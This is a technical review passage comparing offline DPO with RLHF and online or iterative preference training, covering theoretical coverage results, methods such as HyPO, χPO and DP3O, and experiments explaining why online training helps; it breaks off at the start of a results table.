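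Song and colleagues assume that training has gone well on the data, meaning that the reward implied by DPO's policy matches the true reward with a small average squared error, e, over responses from the reference model. Under global coverage, the policy then falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most the order of C_glo √e. Without global coverage, the same accuracy gives no such bound. The proof again uses a third response that the reference model never gives. A policy can give the first two responses slightly too little probability, put the rest on the third, and still count as accurate. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite. A similar argument works for IPO.

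For RLHF, the bound is on the order of C_ε √e, with ε = 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. Because scores are bounded, the optimal policy can be no further than ε from the reference model, so coverage beyond that distance doesn't matter.

However, a policy "near" the reference model can still differ from it greatly. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, ε is 20 nats. This allows a policy that always gives a response to which the reference model assigns a probability of 1 in 485 million, so C_ε is at least 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence allows enormous ratios. RLHF's success on the counterexample also depends partly on the limit on the reward model's scores, because RLHF would fail if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, and DPO has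 no equivalent step.

Both definitions treat each response separately, but a neural network does not. Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with preference data for only 50 of the responses. The best response was not among those 50. DPO and online RLHF both made it more likely, even as the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely, because the preference data showed which features people like. A dataset may therefore cover the features that matter without containing the best responses.

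### Adding unlabelled samples to DPO

DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if one could first discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds 2R/β. Nobody can search through all policies in this way, so Song and colleagues put the limit into the loss as a penalty. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), minimises

L_DPO + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs and estimates the KL divergence from new responses that the policy generates. These responses don't need to be rated, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor PPO's additional network. Some earlier methods add a *forward* KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. This penalty requires no new responses, but it can't directly measure what the policy has started to generate.

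Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on a summarisation dataset and had GPT-4 judge the results. At 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered the KL divergence from 45 nats to 27. At 2.8 billion, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from 69 nats to 49. With three runs per method, the win-rate gain is less than two standard deviations for the smaller model but clearer for the larger one. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO when training made five passes through the data.

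They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on chat data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% before training to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten, the average fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but was almost unchanged with HyPO, at 8.09.

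HyPO's summarisation win rate is still below the published result for PPO in a similar set-up. The explicit KL penalty narrows the gap but does not close it, so coverage near the reference model cannot fully explain it. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better than the one implicit in DPO's policy.

### A stronger penalty on fixed data

Losses such as those of DPO and IPO require global coverage, but other methods can avoid this requirement with the same fixed data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning in which a learner distrusts estimates about actions that its data hardly cover. They measure a policy's coverage by the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. In the three-response example, this average is 1.9 for policy 1 and 8.1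 for policy 2, which differ by a larger factor than the policies' KL divergences do.

χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) changes one line of DPO, replacing log z in the loss with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. The extra term penalises χ² divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy favours a response that was rare under the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 22,000 under a KL penalty, but only by about 11, up to a constant factor, under χPO.

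The number of pairs χPO needs then depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match (*single-policy coverage*), and no longer on how well they cover the policy they cover least. But χPO is only guaranteed to do about as well as any policy the data cover well. If the best response is missing from the data, χPO may avoid bad responses and still never find the best one.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also derives guarantees from single-policy coverage. It explains that earlier pessimistic methods did not scale to language models because they had to compute a set of plausible rewards and then optimise against the worst case in it.

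Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove that standard offline losses, including DPO's, work when the data cover only the optimal policy. Their proof assumes a lower bound on every response's probability. If the reference model wrote the data, that bound already implies global coverage, with a constant that is enormous for long responses, so the result conflicts less with Song and colleagues than it first seems to.

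### How one round improves the next

In all these results the coverage of the data is fixed, but in online training it changes with the policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this change in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, for a form of iterative DPO they call on-policy DPO. Each round trains only on n new pairs, labelled according to people's true preferences, and keeps the original reference model.

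They study a simplified policy that adjusts the reference model's log-probabilities by a weighted sum of known features of the response. Training only has to find the weights. Let r be the distance between the current weights and the ideal ones, and C(r) the worst coverage cost at that distance, meaning how poorly samples from the current policy reveal the features that vary under the ideal one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one round gives

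r_next² ≈ C(r) / n

A smaller distance brings better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. As a rough illustration, suppose the constants are one and C(r) = e²ʳ, a crude upper limit that Kim and colleagues derive. Starting from r = 3 with 100 pairs per round, five rounds reduce the distance to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. By the same formula, 500 pairs that all come from the starting policy reduce it only to 0.90, and reaching 0.11 would take about 31,500 pairs. With only 40 pairs per round, the first round gives a distance of 3.2, which is no improvement, so later rounds don't start with better coverage. In this illustration, the first round needs more than about 45 pairs to reduce the distance.

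The theorem follows the same pattern. Once the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to the starting policy's coverage coefficient C, which is larger when coverage is worse, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Kim and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any offline method that uses only pairs from the starting policy needs at least the order of C/ε² pairs to come within a distance ε of the target. On-policy DPO needs roughly R²/ε² + C log(R/ε) pairs, where R limits the initial distance. Poor coverage therefore adds far fewer pairs online when ε is small, because C multiplies only the logarithm rather than 1/ε². Neither approach has a guarantee below the batch-size threshold.

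The online learner in this theory receives new, correct judgments in every round, but in most online experiments a frozen reward model labels the responses. If that reward model was trained only on response pairs from the starting policy, the lower bound for offline learning applies to the whole procedure, however many new responses the policy generates. The theory therefore supports collecting new judgments, but it can't explain why the online arm in Tang and colleagues' experiments did better than the offline arm using only the original preference data.

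Kim and colleagues' experiments use reward models trained elsewhere, which bring in outside information. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on chat prompts, either on-policy for three rounds or offline for three passes over the first round's data. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 started at 32.0%. It rose to 41.3% with offline DPO, and to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over the three on-policy rounds. On summarisation, offline DPO levelled off and then declined after its first pass, while on-policy DPO continued to improve over five rounds. The on-policy runs also received new labels in each round, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of fresher responses from the effect of more labels.

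The analysis also suggests a better fixed dataset. Before training, Kim and colleagues compute a sampling distribution that is as informative as possible about every feature. If half the pairs come from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough, regardless of the starting policy's coverage. The method requires a known set of features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

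### When the models cannot represent the truth

Unlimited data from the reference model would remove the sampling error, but RLHF and DPO can still differ. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study cases where the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, or the policy is too limited to represent the optimal one. They assume perfect optimisation and compare the final policies by their true reward minus the KL penalty.

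| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| The policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better; online DPO may not close the gap | Either can win; if the two models are equally expressive, RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

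The two methods tie in the top left because they are equivalent there, a known result that Swamy and colleagues also derive. In the bottom left, RLHF learns the true reward and then looks for the best policy it can represent. DPO fits its limited policy to the comparisons in the data, but the policy that fits them best may not earn the highest reward. New samples don't remove this mismatch. In the top right, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO doesn't use a reward model. In the bottom right, online DPO may have an advantage because its samples can concentrate a limited model's accuracy on the responses the policy now gives.

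Shi and colleagues tested these cases on safety preferences with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. They also interpret PPO's success on the code problems of Xu and colleagues, where tests supplied exact rewards, as a case of a good reward and a limited policy. This is plausible, but nobody measured whether the policy was too limited, and PPO's tuning also made a large difference on those problems.

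With finite data, the reward model has a second advantage because its task is simpler. It only has to score complete responses, while DPO's policy has to set the probability of every token, which depends on both the reward and how the reference model would continue from there. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task with d features, only k of which affect the reward for the first token. With n samples, the error in the learned reward falls as k log d / n, while DPO's falls only as d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n. The faster rate requires an estimator that is impractical at scale, and the practical alternative has a much weaker guarantee.

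Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage in their experiments with Pythia, where the separate preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more closely than the DPO policy did and judged newly generated responses more accurately. This supports Song and colleagues' suggestion about what HyPO lacks, and it gives iterative DPO an advantage that doesn't depend on better coverage. Tang and colleagues also cast doubt on coverage as the only explanation, since offline training on a shuffled record of an online run's data did not match the online run.

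### Assumptions that real models break

Several of these theorems assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which real raters can violate. This assumption matters a great deal for χPO because Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage if preferences can take any form. Many theorems also assume that the reference model wrote the stored responses. When other models wrote the responses in a public dataset, the relevant coverage is theirs, which may be better or worse than the reference model's.

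The counterexamples show that good and bad policies can fit the data equally well, but training may never reach the bad ones. Suppose that each response in the three-response example has its own adjustable score and that DPO starts from the reference model. Gradient descent raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, so the policy moves towards always answering A, well away from policy 2. In a real network the responses share parameters, so an update that separates A from B can also raise C, as happened to some responses in Xu and colleagues' artificial task. Agarwal and colleagues point out that stopping early limits how far the parameters can move. A short DPO run may therefore not reach the policies in the counterexamples, but the risk of reaching them grows with longer training.

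## Which part of online training produces the gain?

When a reward model learns from the same preference pairs as an offline policy, online training adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline training end at the same policy under ideal conditions. Online training usually does better in practice, so at least one of those conditions must fail.

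### Two routes to the same policy

A policy can serve as a judge, because the logarithm of the probability it gives a response can count as that response's score. The theorem compares a reward model with policies used in this way, under three assumptions:

1. The reward model can represent exactly the scoring functions that the available policies imply, no more and no fewer.
2. Training finds the best possible solution at every stage.
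3. There is no reference model. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy, H(π), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses.

Let r̂ be the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable under the Bradley-Terry model, and π̂ the policy whose log-probabilities do the same. Then

π̂ = the policy that maximises E_π( r̂(x, y) ) + H(π)

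Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly to the comparisons maximise the same quantity over the same set of functions, so the learned reward r̂ equals log π̂, where π̂ is the directly fitted policy. Reinforcement learning that maximises reward plus entropy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp r̂, which is π̂. For example, suppose that A beat B in 80% of comparisons. The reward model learns a difference of log 4, so reinforcement learning makes A four times as likely as B, as does fitting the policy directly.

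A second theorem, which keeps the reference model, gives the same result for DPO, provided the network can represent the policies that best fit the data.

The result holds for any dataset, however small or narrow, which seems to contradict the coverage theory. In the three-response example, the DPO loss does not determine the probability of the unjudged response C. Neither does a reward model that can give C any score, so the two methods have the same set of possible solutions. Song and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they limited the reward model's scores.

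### Replaying an online run

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gain in 2024, using the golden preference model and the smaller proxy from their main comparison.

Tang and colleagues first tested whether the gain comes from coverage. An online policy changes as it trains, so its responses may be more varied than those in a fixed dataset. They saved every batch from an online run, about 4,000 batches of 32 prompts, with two responses to each prompt and the proxy's label for which was better. Training the starting model on this record in its original order repeats the online run, because the same data produce the same updates. They then shuffled the record, which left the prompts, responses and labels unchanged but meant that the policy no longer trained on the responses in the order they were generated.

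Overall, the shuffled record did little better than the original offline data, although it should have worked about as well as the online run if coverage explained the gain. On the Chatbot Arena votes, it came much closer to the online result. Performance dropped only when the order was thoroughly mixed. The policy therefore seems to benefit from responses that resemble what it would currently write, even if they aren't exactly its own.

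The shuffled record also contained the proxy's judgments, so having a separate judge label plenty of relevant responses was not enough either.

Two of the later tests weaken the case against coverage. In one, Tang and colleagues tested whether the offline policy did worse because IPO contrasts two responses. They replaced IPO with a loss that only makes the winning response more likely. Online training kept its advantage, again except on Chatbot Arena, so the contrast is not the main cause. But with this loss, training on the shuffled record matched the online run quite well. One possible reason is that much of the training under a contrastive loss goes toward making losing responses less likely, which helps little if the policy would never write them.

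In the other test, Tang and colleagues enlarged the policy from 770 million parameters to 3 billion and 11 billion, while keeping the proxy the same size. With larger policies, the shuffled record came much closer to the online result on two of three tasks. Ordinary offline training also moved closer, but more slowly. Increasing the policy's size did not close the gap in this range, and they could not tell whether the gap would level off or keep shrinking. They also trained the larger models with smaller batches and fewer steps. The evidence against coverage as the explanation is therefore strong for a small policy trained with IPO, but much weaker for larger policies or other losses.

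### Good responses and good classifiers

Offline datasets often contain mediocre responses, which might hurt a policy trained on them. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the final policy of an online run, which had a very high win rate, and used it to generate both responses to every prompt. The golden model labelled the pairs. The policy trained offline on this dataset was only slightly better than the starting model, and its win rate stayed low.

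This is quite firm evidence against the idea that offline training only needs better responses, since the responses were good and the labels came from the model that defined the truth. It also conflicts with the theory behind IPO. In theory, the best policy for the IPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( p(y beats μ | x) / τ )

where μ is the policy that wrote the data. One would therefore expect training to improve on μ. The trained policies were far worse than μ. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that μ gives every possible response some probability. In practice, samples from a highly trained policy cover only a small part of what the starting model might write.

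Another possible explanation is that the proxy classifies preferences more accurately than the offline policy. A policy trained with IPO can be used as a classifier by picking the response in each pair whose probability has increased more relative to the reference model. Offline policies reached a peak accuracy of about 70% on their training pairs, while the proxies reached 70% to 90%. The proxy was also clearly more accurate on responses from the online run.

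A policy's accuracy as a classifier was a poor predictor of the quality of its responses. The offline policies classified the stored pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies were right less than half the time but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. Improving a policy's classification of the stored pairs is therefore unlikely to close the gap between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of a separate judge, so it may still matter.

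The probabilities of the stored responses help explain how a policy can classify pairs well but generate poor responses. In every run, the winning responses became less likely over time, and the fall was steepest in the offline runs. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a winner by 3 and that of the loser by 8. The difference between these drops is 5, which is exactly the IPO target at τ = 0.1, so the loss is zero. The policy classifies the pair correctly, but it has moved probability away from both responses and towards others that the dataset may not contain. Online training uses responses that the current policy is likely to generate, so the judge's feedback can soon correct a shift in the wrong direction.

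Even the online policies classified their own samples no better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal policy would classify them perfectly. All these policies were therefore far from the perfect optimisation that Swamy and colleagues' theorem assumes.

### Data close to the starting model

After these mostly negative results, Tang and colleagues looked for a fixed dataset that would work better. They varied which policies generated the two responses in each pair and used the golden model to label all the new pairs.

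| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the starting model? | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset, similar to two samples from the starting model | Both | Among the best |
| Starting model and an online policy after 800 steps | One | Among the best |
| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Neither | Clearly worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, twice | Neither | Clearly worse |

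Neither higher-quality responses nor greater contrast between them made up for a dataset's distance from the starting model. Two datasets did best, and their ranking depended on the task. The original dataset was close to the starting model because that model had been fine-tuned on its responses. Developers using public data from other models may gain more by generating new pairs before offline training.

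Tang and colleagues attribute the result to the first stage of training. If at least one response in each pair comes from the starting model, the data are nearly on-policy at first and can produce a solid initial improvement. The offline data become less on-policy as the policy changes. This account supports their view that on-policy sampling is essential, but it does not explain why such sampling should help when all the labels come from old preferences.

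### One checkpoint, one loss, one set of pairs

Swamy and colleagues make this objection, pointing out that one could in principle compute the best policy from a known reward function without sampling. They designed their experiments to match the conditions of their theorem as closely as possible.

1. They fine-tuned Pythia models on a dataset of forum posts and summaries.
2. From this checkpoint, they trained one copy with offline DPO on about 93,000 human preference pairs.
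3. They trained another copy on the same pairs as a reward model, adding only a layer that outputs a score.
4. For the online arm, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst.
5. DPO then trained the policy on these new pairs, with the same hyperparameters as in the offline arm.

The policy generated all its summaries before this last stage, so the procedure is one round of iterative DPO. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the following win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the evaluator and three training runs per method.

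| | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, online DPO from the starting model scored about six points higher than offline DPO at both model sizes. In the smaller model, adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO also helped far more than adding a second offline pass. Training with the reward model could therefore still improve a policy that had already trained on the same human judgments as the reward model.

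Swamy and colleagues also measured how well the policies fitted the preference data, together with their KL divergence from the reference model, to check that the online policies were not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. A round of online DPO improved this combined objective too. Offline DPO had therefore not reached the best value, so the assumption of perfect optimisation fails here. They reply that optimisation is equally imperfect in offline and online training. Both use the same procedure, but the optimiser may still have an easier task with one set of pairs than with the other.

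The online and stored pairs differ in how they were chosen, as well as in who wrote the responses. Each online pair consists of the two extremes of 25 samples, whereas the stored pairs are whatever the original data collection produced. The clearer contrast may have helped the online arm, although contrast alone did not help in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues use variations of this experiment to argue against several explanations, including that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, closes only part of the gap, and that both of their arms use the same DPO regularisation. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the responses in its training pairs, and in the online arm those are responses the policy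 is likely to give.

Another possibility is that extra samples make it easier to find a good policy even if they contain no new information, much as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier without changing its solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding the prompts from the fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. More samples of the same kind added little, but the original number may already have been enough, so the test does not show that the first samples were unimportant.

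They also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The human preference pairs compare summaries from many policies, whereas in a new dataset the starting model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO on the new pairs reached 56.8% at 1.4 billion parameters, and online DPO from the starting model reached 58.8%. A round of online DPO after offline DPO reached 65.2%, so the reward model was still useful when trained only on the starting model's summaries.

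The same numbers fit the findings of Tang and colleagues on how close the stored responses are to the starting model's own output. Once the stored responses came from the starting model, offline DPO did almost as well as online DPO from that model. But this dataset also had labels from GPT-4o, the same model that judged the final summaries, so part of offline DPO's improvement may come from learning the evaluator's preferences.

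The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies do, and Swamy and colleagues agree that this happens. On held-out pairs, the reward model gave the recorded preferences a likelihood of 0.593 at 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 0.567 for a policy used as a judge without a reference model, and 0.526 for a DPO policy. These figures partly reflect confidence, and DPO's β of 0.05 keeps its implied probabilities close to one half, so the ranking tests are more convincing. When each judge picked the best of up to 25 new summaries, the reward model's choices were also the best of the three judges' and the DPO policy's were the worst. This leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and training data should differ in this way.

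### Why judging may be easier to learn

Like Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than finding that path, which requires knowing which way to turn in every cell.

Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained by gradient descent tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even when they are large enough to represent both. With limited preference data, the reward model therefore learns a fairly simple reward function that fits the data, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for it. This means RLHF considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while offline training has to choose among all policies. Swamy and colleagues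 prove that offline training would find the same policy as RLHF if it could choose from only the same small set, as long as the network can represent every policy in the set.

DPO seems to avoid this problem, since its loss treats the policy as a reward model. But a policy's output for each token is closer to what reinforcement learning calls a Q-function, an estimate of how well things can go after a given action:

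Q(prefix, next token) = log of the sum of exp r(x, y) over all responses y that begin this way

DPO has to learn this sum over continuations directly from the preference pairs, while RLHF learns only the reward r from them and leaves the rest to the reinforcement learning stage.

Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, which vary the size of the reward model, support the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a reward model of the policy's size. A larger reward model didn't help a small policy. These results suggest that the reward model needs less capacity than the policy, although a shortage of preference data could also explain why larger reward models did little better.

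They then tried to remove the gap in two experiments. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53, so writing should be little harder than judging. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. In the second, they made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference that the models could not see. A reward model could judge this reliably only by knowing the references, and a policy that knew them could write them out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, the further online round 0.352, and a second offline pass 0.358.

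The hypothesis predicts these results, but so do other explanations. A fixed dataset covers short responses far better than long ones. If each token has a probability of one half, a given five-token response has a probability of 1 in 32, and a given 53-token response has a probability of about 1 in 9 quadrillion. Coverage could therefore also explain the small gain on two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model could not learn the hidden references, and online training with a poor reward model should bring little benefit, whatever the reason it usually works. The stored pairs were also the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting model, so offline training already used contrasting responses close to the model's own.

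The hypothesis also predicts that the gap would vanish with unlimited preference data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. When Swamy and colleagues trained both arms on different fractions of their dataset, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points. They conclude that even the full dataset is far too small to determine a good policy. That may be right, but a constant gap is not evidence for the prediction. Seeing the gap close would not settle the matter either, because the lower bound of Kim and colleagues also allows offline training to catch up, given enough pairs.

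### A separate judge without new responses

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the separate preference model. If they are right, an offline method should be able to get some of that advantage. They tested this in the same simulated setting where they compared offline and iterative DPO.

Their method is distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O). It has three steps:

1. Train a preference model on the stored pairs, starting from the same checkpoint as the policy.
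2. Have it estimate, for every stored pair, the probability p̂ that the recorded winner is really the better response.
3. Train the policy on the same pairs, using a mixture of the recorded label and this estimate as the target.

If p_π is the probability that the policy implies for the recorded winner, as in DPO, the loss for one pair is

L_DP3O = − q log p_π − (1 − q) log(1 − p_π), where q = α + (1 − α) p̂

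At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At α = 0 the policy is trained to match the preference model's estimate, p̂. If p̂ is 0.7 and β is 0.05, this loss is lowest when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by about 17, and any larger gap increases it. Training thus takes into account how close the preference model rates each pair, but the policy generates no new responses during training.

With the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The average in the table combines win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

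| | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against preferred responses | Average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's. This is fair when the comparison is with the starting model, but DP3O closed only about 40% of the gap when the comparison was with the preferred responses.

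Softer labels alone don't explain the improvement. Two methods that soften every label by the same amount averaged 54.7% and 58.3%, below ordinary DPO. DP3O also did worse when the estimates came from a DPO policy instead of a separate preference model. On real preference data, DP3O had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than DPO, both with Mistral 7B (17.6% versus 15.1%) and with Llama 3 8B (19.3% versus 18.2%).

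### What each judge memorises

To explain why the separate model judges better, Zhang and colleagues compare how many different preference functions each kind of model can represent. In an idealised setting with a finite set F of candidate functions that includes the true one, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best-fitting function has an error of at most

2 log( |F| / δ ) / n

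where n is the number of pairs and the error is a squared distance between estimated and true preference probabilities. A smaller set gives a better guarantee. In Pythia 1.4B, the preference model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters and produces one number per response. The policy's output layer has about 103 million and produces a probability for every possible next token. Zhang and colleagues argue that the policy can therefore represent more preference functions, although both models share the same large network underneath.

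In one experiment, the winner of every training pair was assigned at random, so there was nothing to learn. After three passes through the data, DPO had memorised the random labels. Its training loss was close to zero, and its loss on pairs with the original labels had risen. The separate preference model's loss stayed near chance on both sets. This difference appeared at every value of β tested.

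Memorisation matters even without deliberately corrupted labels. In the main experiment, preference labels are sampled from the gold model's probabilities, so about 30% of them favour the response it scores lower. A DPO policy that fits every label learns many of these accidental choices along with the real preferences. However, the random-label test measures how readily each model memorises under one training recipe, not necessarily how many functions it could represent. The training set also had only 4,700 prompts, which made memorising relatively easy, so accidental labels may have mattered more than they would in a large dataset.

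Swamy and colleagues attribute the separate judge's advantage to the task, which has a simple reward function that the judge can learn. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to the form of the model, which would make a separate judge less prone to memorising even if the true reward were complicated.

### Fresh responses or a better judge

Zhang and colleagues ran another experiment that helps measure how much of the gain comes from the judge and how much from the responses. They ran iterative DPO with a judge derived from the policy's own probabilities, and also combined new responses with DP3O's soft labels. With the earlier results, this gives four average win rates.

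| | Stored responses | New responses in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model with soft labels | 68.0% | 74.3% |

Adding new responses alone raised offline DPO's win rate by 3.5 points, and adding a separate preference model alone raised it by 4.7. Adding both raised it by 11 points, somewhat more than the sum of 8.2. With 2,500 test prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about a point, so the extra benefit of combining them may be partly chance. But neither change alone seems to account for the whole gain.

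This fits the shuffled record of Tang and colleagues, in which a separate judge had labelled every pair, but most responses were used at a different point in training from when they were generated. It also fits the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, where a single batch of responses from the starting model was enough for a clear improvement. Those responses were close to what the policy would produce for at least the early part of training, whereas many in the shuffled record came from policies that had moved much further from the starting model. A good judge appears to help most when it labels responses that the policy might produce.

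All three groups found that a separate model judges responses better than a policy trained on the same pairs. This is compatible with the finding that a policy's own accuracy doesn't predict how well it writes, because that finding concerns the policy rather than the model that labels the new responses. The groups disagree about on-policy sampling. Tang and colleagues consider it fundamental, while Swamy and colleagues consider it mainly a practical way to find the policy that a simple reward implies. The results of Zhang and colleagues support a position between these two, but they come from one small simulated setting.

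An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the source of the responses and the judge independently. The responses could come from the original dataset, the starting model or the current policy, with equally strong contrasts between preferred and rejected responses. For each source, one group of policies would learn from the preferences of a separate preference model, and another from those of a DPO policy used as a judge. If fresh responses help in themselves, policies trained on the current policy's responses should perform best with either judge.

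Experimenters could also add noise to the better judge until both judges were equally accurate on the policy's new responses. If the results then became equal, the separate model's advantage would come from its accuracy. To find out where that accuracy comes from, experimenters could keep the length of the responses fixed and replace a simple reward with a complicated one that can still be learned from the preference data. Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that the separate judge would lose most of its advantage, whereas Zhang and colleagues' account predicts that it would keep some of it. The two-word summaries changed the number of possible responses, and the ROUGE-L test gave the judge nothing it could learn. This test would avoid both problems.

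## How often must the model generate new responses?

An online run can tolerate some delay between generating a response and training on it. In most experiments that have varied this delay, policies trained on responses from a slightly older copy of themselves ended up about as good as policies always trained on fresh responses. The safe delay depends on the loss, the size of the policy and how much each training step changes it.

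### The refresh interval

Suppose the software keeps two copies of the policy, one that trains and one that generates responses, and updates the generating copy with the trained weights after every s training steps. With s = 1, training is fully online. With s infinite, the generating copy remains the starting model, so the run amounts to offline training on the starting model's own responses. Anything in between is semi-online. When the policy trains on a response, that response is between 0 and s − 1 updates out of date, a delay engineers call staleness. The average is (s − 1)/2, or about 50 updates at s = 100. Iterative DPO with a handful of rounds has a very large s.

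Lanchantin and colleagues varied s and kept the starting model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), the prompts and the labeller the same. For mathematics, they used NuminaMath, a public collection of problems, and removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, leaving about 261,000. In the DPO runs, they paired a random correct answer from the policy with a random incorrect one, and skipped any problem where the answers were all correct or all incorrect. The GRPO runs trained on groups of eight answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of test problems.

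| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO achieved slightly more than half of the online gain. Refreshing every 100 steps (s = 100), or once every 6,400 problems with batches of 64, was enough to get the rest. Quality did not decline steadily as s grew, and s = 10 did slightly worse than s = 100 on two of the three tests. Most of these small differences are probably noise. The standard errors are a little over one point on Math500 and about five on AMC23, and they would be larger if they included variation between training runs as well as variation among the 50 sampled answers per problem.

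The offline and online mathematics runs also differed in how they treated the reference model. It stayed fixed in the offline run, but in the semi-online and online DPO runs it was updated along with the copy of the model that wrote the responses. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point at the same β, which may explain part of the offline run's disadvantage. With a fixed reference, though, online DPO sometimes collapsed into very short answers.

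The runs on open-ended instructions kept the reference model fixed, which makes them a cleaner comparison. The policy answered 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a published reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers. DPO trained on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, a similar benchmark with harder requests.

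| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
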